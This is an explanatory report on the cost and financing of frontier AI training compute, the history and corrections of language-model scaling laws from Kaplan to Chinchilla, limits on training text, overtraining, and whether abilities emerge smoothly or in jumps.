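Anthropic's disclosures in late 2026 suggest an even wider gap. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still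 have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

Denain and Wu's method turns this into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 94 million chip-hours and costs about $190 million on H100-class chips that run at 30 percent of their peak and rent for $2 an hour. Using Denain and Wu's full ranges for rental prices and pretraining utilization, the cost is between $120 million and $560 million.

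### Company bills and capital spending

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, enough for about 50 such runs. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3× a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These figures include the cost of answering users' questions as well as research, so they don't measure the cost of making models alone.

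The developers' bills also exclude most construction spending. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent computing power, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others build the data centers and buy the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI expected spending across the whole industry to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. Adding that spending to the developers' bills would count the same chips twice, because the owners recover the cost through rent.

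| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| One final run of 10²⁶ FLOP | about $0.2 billion |
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | about $0.5 billion |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion |
| AI capital spending, all companies, 2026 | approaching $1 trillion a year |

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

Epoch AI's two headline rates give the split between cheaper computation and higher spending. Training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year and price-performance 1.49×, so spending on a run has to grow by

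5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4× a year

That is close to Epoch AI's separate figure of 3.5× a year for growth in training costs. The match is less exact than it appears, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend covers only 2023 to 2025. If the older rate of 30 percent a year held for most of the period, spending had to grow 3.8× a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for at most a quarter of the growth in training compute.

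Their share was probably larger before 2023. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about 4× a year, while Cottier and colleagues found that costs were growing 2.4× a year, so a dollar must have bought about 1.7 times as much compute each year as the year before. Developers were moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in those years, which gave them a large one-time gain.

Sutton gives the exponentially falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson. But cheaper operations account for a factor of at most about 54 in the billionfold growth in training compute between AlexNet and Grok 4. Larger budgets account for the remaining factor of nearly 20 million. A developer who still had $11 to spend could now do a run about 50 times the size of AlexNet's, or roughly a twenty-millionth the size of Grok 4's.

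Sutton's premise holds up much better over the 70 years he was writing about. Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, with little help from rising budgets. Falling prices also helped cause the later spending, since nobody would have put hundreds of millions of dollars into neural networks if researchers had not first shown, on cheap graphics cards, that they worked. And chips may keep getting cheaper for a long time, while budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster than the price of an operation, because better methods contribute too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5× to 10× a year.

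### Whether the money will last

A run like Grok 4's would cost about $660 million on H100s at 2025 prices. If the cost of the largest run grew by a factor of 3.4 each year from there, it would reach $300 billion in mid-2030, nearly a third of what the industry is investing in 2026.

So far, revenue has kept up with costs. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue would still more than quadruple in a year if it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter.

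Investors have also been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last, pays 8.5 percent.

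Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Information has argued that capital is now the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Epoch AI has the better evidence for the next year or two, since the loans exist. But they depend on suppliers with strong credit, and Anthropic's total commitments, at $895 billion, are about 18 times as large. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that around $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030. This averages a little over $100 billion a year. At its current growth rate, Anthropic's compute bill would pass that amount within a year.

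### Whether there will be enough chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5× a year, down from 6× in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, manufacturers in 2025 were short of high-bandwidth memory (the stacked chips that feed data to a processor) and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor, but not of the processors themselves.

Scarcity has pushed up the price of using chips even as new ones offer more performance per dollar. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, put spot prices more than 40 percent above their February low. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, about half its computing bill, according to *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese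 business site 财经网. The company says such capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled each year, they would have 40 percent in two and a half years and around 80 percent in five.

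After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the industry. For new capacity to keep growing 4× a year while price-performance improves 1.49× a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. That spending is already almost 1 percent of world output, so it would reach about 7 percent in two years and 20 percent in three. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. If spending leveled off, cheaper chips would still let training compute grow 49 percent a year, but a fivefold increase would take four years instead of one.

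## Scaling laws: how loss falls as compute grows

A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can't try it several times, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of text in advance. Scaling laws make it possible to choose these in advance because loss falls along smooth curves that researchers can measure on small, cheap models and extend to large ones.

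### Learning curves in four fields

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu measured such curves before anyone applied them to large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading networks for translation, language, images and speech on larger and larger pieces of the same dataset. For each piece, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

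On every task, error fell as a power of the amount of data.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9× |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10× |
| Translation | 0.128 | 220× |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600× |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000× |

The figures in the last column hold only if the curve continues that far. The rows are only roughly comparable because they measure error in different ways. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would have made error fall much faster with scale.

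Better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. For example, changing the training algorithm cut the error in predicting characters by about 5 percent at every amount of data. If that held generally, a better design would bring a one-time gain while more data would keep reducing the error, which is close to Sutton's view. But Hestness and colleagues tested only a few designs, and none was a Transformer.

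The power law covers only the middle of a learning curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. Some error also remains however much data it gets, for instance because some labels are wrong. A network that is too small stops improving early. One speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

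### The 2020 laws for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss of Transformers depends on model size, data and compute. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a network works with, because the trends looked cleaner without them.

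When only the model's size limited it, the loss was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

which gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The laws for data and compute have the same form.

| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, split in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

The laws held over six orders of magnitude in model size, eight in compute and two in data. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers but fell behind on later ones.

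Kaplan and colleagues also found that, as compute (C) increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, and it was most efficient to stop training them while their loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. GPT-3 followed within months, and developers later built even larger models but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

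Kaplan and colleagues pointed out a contradiction in their own laws. They recommended increasing data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, though the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a Transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. A simpler explanation is that they recommended too little data. If data grows with the square root of compute, the contradiction nearly disappears, because the data law then gives an exponent of 0.0475, almost the same as the compute law's 0.050.

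### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached that conclusion by experiment. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. Then, for each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss.
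2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. On a fixed budget a small model gets a lot of text and a large one gets little, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the models.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

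E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
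|---|---|---|
| Lowest training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Parabolas | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

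The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla used a newer training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, and its larger dataset was more likely to contain some of the test passages. The comparison also covered only one pair of large models. But a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP gave the same result. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, the best size according to DeepMind's curves, beat one with 4.7 billion, the best size according to Kaplan's law.

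### Deriving the best split

The best split follows from the loss formula and the rule C = 6ND. For a fixed amount of compute, choosing N also fixes the data, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B × (6N/C)ᵝ

As N grows, the middle term shrinks and the last term grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

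−αA/Nᵅ⁺¹ + βB × (6/C)ᵝ × Nᵝ⁻¹ = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

The left side is proportional to how much a 1 percent larger model would lower the loss, and the right side to how much 1 percent more text would lower it. Both changes require the same amount of extra compute. If one side were larger, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute toward it.

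Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)ᵃ and D = (1/G) × (C/6)ᵇ

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β), and G is αA/(βB) raised to the power 1/(α + β). Putting these back into the formula shows that the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β).

If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half. With a hundred times as much compute, the optimal model is then ten times as large and is trained on ten times as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Kaplan's exponents would require β to be 2.7 times α.

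### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and programs usually raise it during a short warmup, then lower it gradually until the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same 131-billion-token schedule for nearly all their models. Models they evaluated partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rates, so short runs looked worse than they should have.

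That explanation was mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) copied the 2020 setup, got a similar result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all.

| Change to the experiment | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| None (close copy of the 2020 setup) | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
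| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings to each model size, at a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's own figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10 percent for the largest models in the test and about 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models should have finished training by then. The final row matches Chinchilla even though the learning rate never falls, so Porian and colleagues could rule out the schedule as the main cause.

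Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to the uncounted embedding parameters. By their approximation, a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters has about 10 million more in its embeddings, while for a model with 100 billion the embeddings add only 0.2 percent. When they used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in Kaplan's range of sizes, without counting embeddings, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

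The two studies differ on how much of the gap was due to counting. In Porian's experiments, correcting the count closed less than half of it. Both studies attribute the problem to very small models, in which parts of the network that hardly matter at full size use most of the compute. Developers then used the result to choose the shape of models thousands of times larger.

### The 2024 replication

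Chinchilla's own formula had a problem too. It implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit without the original data. They recovered 245 of the training runs from a figure in the DeepMind paper, using each dot's position to find the model's size and compute, and its color to find the loss. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

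| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Two mistakes explain the difference. DeepMind's paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best constants, as the DeepMind researchers confirmed. The early stop also explains why they reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

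With the corrected constants, the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods agree. The Chinchilla paper's advice was therefore sound, despite the errors in its best-known equation. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from those given by a standard formula. They repeated the fit with each set of counts, and the ratio stayed near 20.

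### What a hundredfold increase buys

The corrected constants give G = 0.1196, a = 0.513 and b = 0.487. For 10²³ FLOP, the best model size is

N = 0.1196 × (10²³ ÷ 6)^0.513 ≈ 29 billion

and the same steps for 10²⁵ FLOP complete the table.

| | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29 billion | 312 billion |
| Tokens | 566 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 19 | 17 |
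| Loss from limited size | 0.110 | 0.048 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.105 | 0.046 |
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 2.032 | 1.912 |

At $2 per chip-hour and 30 percent of peak speed, the smaller run would cost about $190,000 and the larger one about $19 million. The larger run's loss is 6 percent lower. Its perplexity is 6.8, compared with 7.6 for the smaller run and a lowest possible value of 6.2.

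The total loss falls so little because most of it is E, which no amount of compute can remove. The part above E falls by 56 percent. Each halving of that part takes 49 times as much compute. A further hundredfold increase, to 10²⁷ FLOP, would bring the total loss to 1.859. The formula doesn't show how much such a fall would help someone using the model, because that depends on how loss relates to ability.

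The formula also implies that a model with the best split between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute.

### Theories of why the curves are power laws

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws. Several theories now produce power laws from simple assumptions.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2021 paper co-written by Kaplan, is one of the papers that explain scaling laws through geometry. In this account, each piece of data is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a network makes its prediction for a new point from the nearest training points. Halving the distance between neighboring points takes 2ᵈ times as many points. If the error shrinks as a power of that distance, it also shrinks as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. Language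 would have a small exponent because its data has many dimensions.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different theory, in which a model learns a long list of separate skills and facts, most of them rare. Suppose the item at position k on the list comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k¹⁺ˢ, and a model has learned the n most common items. The remaining loss comes from the rarer items, whose frequencies add up to roughly a constant times 1/nˢ. If ten times the parameters let a model learn ten times as many items, loss falls as a power law, because each new item comes up less often than the ones before. The theory depends on the data already following a power law. Language does follow some, such as Zipf's law, by which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common.

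Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether scaling laws require a power law in the training data. They made a network of about 8,000 points and joined random pairs with about 50,000 links. Their training "text" listed the points visited by a walker following a random link at each step. No point was far more common than the rest, and from any point each link was equally likely, so the data contained no power laws. They then trained small Transformers to predict the next point.

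The loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted far worse. So the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none, although power laws in the data may still set the slope for language. The geometric theory doesn't obviously apply either, since the points are labels with no smooth space around them.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on increasingly realistic text, starting with text in which each word depended only on the one before, then text written by tiny Transformers, and finally real web pages. As the text became more realistic, the exponent for parameters fell from about 1 to about 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The structure of the data evidently affects the slope, but nobody can yet calculate the slope from the data alone. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation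 to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism.

### Curvature on logarithmic axes

Kaplan's laws have no constant like E, so they are straight lines on logarithmic axes. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that leaving out the constant is a serious mistake. When they fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia family with and without a constant, the exponents differed by a factor of almost two, and the fit without one had nearly ten times the squared error.

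On logarithmic axes, the slope of the corrected Chinchilla formula is about 0.051 at 10²⁰ FLOP, almost exactly Kaplan's exponent for compute, but it drops to 0.019 by 10²³ FLOP and 0.009 by 10²⁵. A straight line therefore described the models OpenAI trained well but is unreliable for much larger ones. Extending the curve as a straight line from around 10²⁰ FLOP would predict a loss below E, the lowest the formula allows, shortly before 10²³ FLOP.

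The Chinchilla formula may also be too simple. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same DeepMind data with a small neural network and cut the error on held-out runs almost in half. In their fit, β varied from about 0.3 to 0.6 with model size, whereas the formula treats it as a constant. Their exponents for the best split were still 0.48 and 0.50, so the simple formula is accurate enough for estimating that split.

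### Extrapolating to larger models

The largest budget in DeepMind's parabola experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 190 times as much compute, and Grok 4 about 170,000 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponent. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, an error of 0.02 changes the recommended model size by 20 percent, and the gap between Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50 changes it by a factor of eight. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating it for large models.

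The constants also depend on the data. Developers at DeepSeek found that better text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. E, like any loss figure, applies only to the text and tokens it was measured on.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the most popular fitting method can misplace the point of lowest loss, especially when the tested model sizes are off-center, because it fits parabolas to loss curves that are not true parabolas. They estimate that it overstated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent in Meta's data for Llama 3.

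Yet that mistake would have wasted only 6.5 percent of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, or about $1.4 million. Loss changes so little near the best model size that a developer can miss that size by a wide margin and waste little compute. This is reassuring for anyone who has to extrapolate, and it helps explain why Kaplan's error went unnoticed for two years.

### Running out of text

If training data has to grow as fast as models do, developers may run out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion.

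In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal run would need that much text at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in the spring of 2028. The low and high estimates of the stock move that date about a year and a half earlier or later.

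Repeating text helps up to a point. The Chinchilla fits assume that a model sees almost all of its text only once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 runs on repeated text. They found that each further pass over the same text is worth less than the one before:

value in passes over fresh text = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

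where R is the number of repeats after the first pass.

| Passes over the same text | Worth this many passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is therefore almost as good as having four times as much text, but after about forty passes, further passes add little. Villalobos and colleagues already allowed for some repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so a developer can't multiply that figure by 16.

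### Training small models for longer

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is the best choice only in that sense. A developer also pays each time someone uses the model, in proportion to its number of parameters. It can therefore make sense to train a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining.

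The 29-billion-parameter model in the 10²³ FLOP example trains on 566 billion tokens. Under the corrected formula, a model half that size can reach the same loss by training on 1.4 trillion tokens. This takes 26 percent more training compute but halves the compute for every answer. The savings offset the extra training compute once the smaller model has processed about 880 billion tokens in use, or 88,000 tokens for each of ten million users.

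Shrinking the model further soon requires much more compute. A model a quarter of the original size would need 4.5 times the training compute to reach the same loss, and one with fewer than about 4.3 billion parameters could never reach it with any amount of training text. Developers who want small models therefore usually accept a somewhat higher loss. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

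Overtraining also uses up text sooner. A run at 100 tokens per parameter would need 300 trillion tokens at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is only about 20 percent more compute than Colossus 2 could supply in 100 days. According to Czech and colleagues, developers still often train the largest models in their families near the compute-optimal ratio and overtrain mainly the small and medium-sized ones.

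## From lower loss to measured abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users care whether the model can add numbers, write working programs or answer questions correctly. The most direct evidence that compute improves these abilities comes from comparing models of different sizes that the same developer trained with the same method.

### GPT-3's eight sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight had the same general design and processed 300 billion tokens from the same mix of text, so the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. Brown and colleagues tested all eight on 42 benchmarks and found that average accuracy rose steadily with size, and faster when the prompt contained worked examples. The larger models were apparently better at learning a task from its prompt.

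Little besides scale differed between the eight models, so scale almost certainly caused the improvement. But results varied a lot around the average, and Brown and colleagues warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. Even the largest model did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### GPT-4's coding score, forecast in advance

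HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each one, and a program checks whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's results on most of these problems before training had finished, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast used this formula:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

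C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. The left side is zero when a model solves every problem on every try, and it grows as the pass rate falls. The formula is a power law, like the ones for loss.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

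This is strong evidence that a practical skill can improve as predictably as loss. But the method works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It can't forecast success on the problems developers would most like to know about, which are those that only a much larger model can solve.

OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

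Most developers may also be unable to rely on a thousandfold extrapolation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to forecast the pass rates of a 12-billion-parameter model from models trained with less compute. The errors settled at about 10 percent once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the fit used only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The test covered one family of models and one benchmark.

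### Compute and performance across many systems

Comparisons across systems are much broader than these experiments but harder to interpret. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in "The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" (2022). Computing power statistically explained 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. Steady gains required exponential growth in computing power, as they do in language models.

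In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI compared language models' benchmark scores with their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his result as showing that performance is moderately predictable from compute. It adds that forecasts are especially hard before scores on a benchmark start to climb steeply.

Scores on individual tests can change very differently from the average. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score on a simulated bar exam rose from about the 10th percentile of test takers to about the 90th. The score for GRE writing, part of a graduate admissions test, stayed at 4 out of 6, and the score on a school mathematics contest fell from 36 to 30 out of 150.

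A correlation over time can't show how much of an improvement compute caused, because newer systems usually have more compute, better methods and better data. Suppose frontier compute grows 5× a year and better methods make each FLOP three times as effective each year. Performance then improves as if compute had grown 15× a year. Someone who plots scores against compute alone will credit each tenfold increase in compute with about 1.7 times its true effect (log 15 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.68), though the fit could still look excellent.

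Comparing models that share a method helps separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues did this with three families of Meta's Llama models and also fitted a line through every model whose compute they could estimate. The line through all the models was about 30 percent steeper than the trend within the Llama families, as one would expect if better methods produced some of the gains that appear to come from compute. AlphaGo's results on larger and smaller machines are also good evidence of compute's effect, because the method stayed the same.

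### Jumps in ability

In some controlled comparisons, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then quickly climbs well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
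|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Math word problems, writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

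The last row shows that a model's failure can mislead researchers about its cause. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context when given one worked example, and Brown and colleagues suspected its design, in which the model reads only from left to right. PaLM succeeded on the task with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

These thresholds aren't fixed. Google researchers found that training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same behavior from smaller models. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower such thresholds too.

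If abilities really appear without warning, nobody can test the current model to find out what the next one will be able to do. This matters for business and also for safety, because some of the new abilities could be dangerous.

### How smooth gains produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

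chance that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

In a hypothetical test, a ten-token answer counts only if every token is correct. The loss per token on such answers starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The probability of a correct token is *e* to the power of minus the loss.

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance each token is right | Average wrong tokens | Chance the whole answer is right |
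|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall at every step. The score in the last column stays near zero for the first hundredfold increase in compute, then rises to 61 percent over the next thousandfold. The second model would answer about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

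The negative logarithm of the last column also halves at each step, so it follows the formula OpenAI used for HumanEval. OpenAI could therefore forecast a pass rate that would look like a jump on an ordinary graph, as long as it could measure the tiny pass rates of small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, performance on the longer problems jumped as the models got larger, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct. With a larger set of test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance on exact answers.

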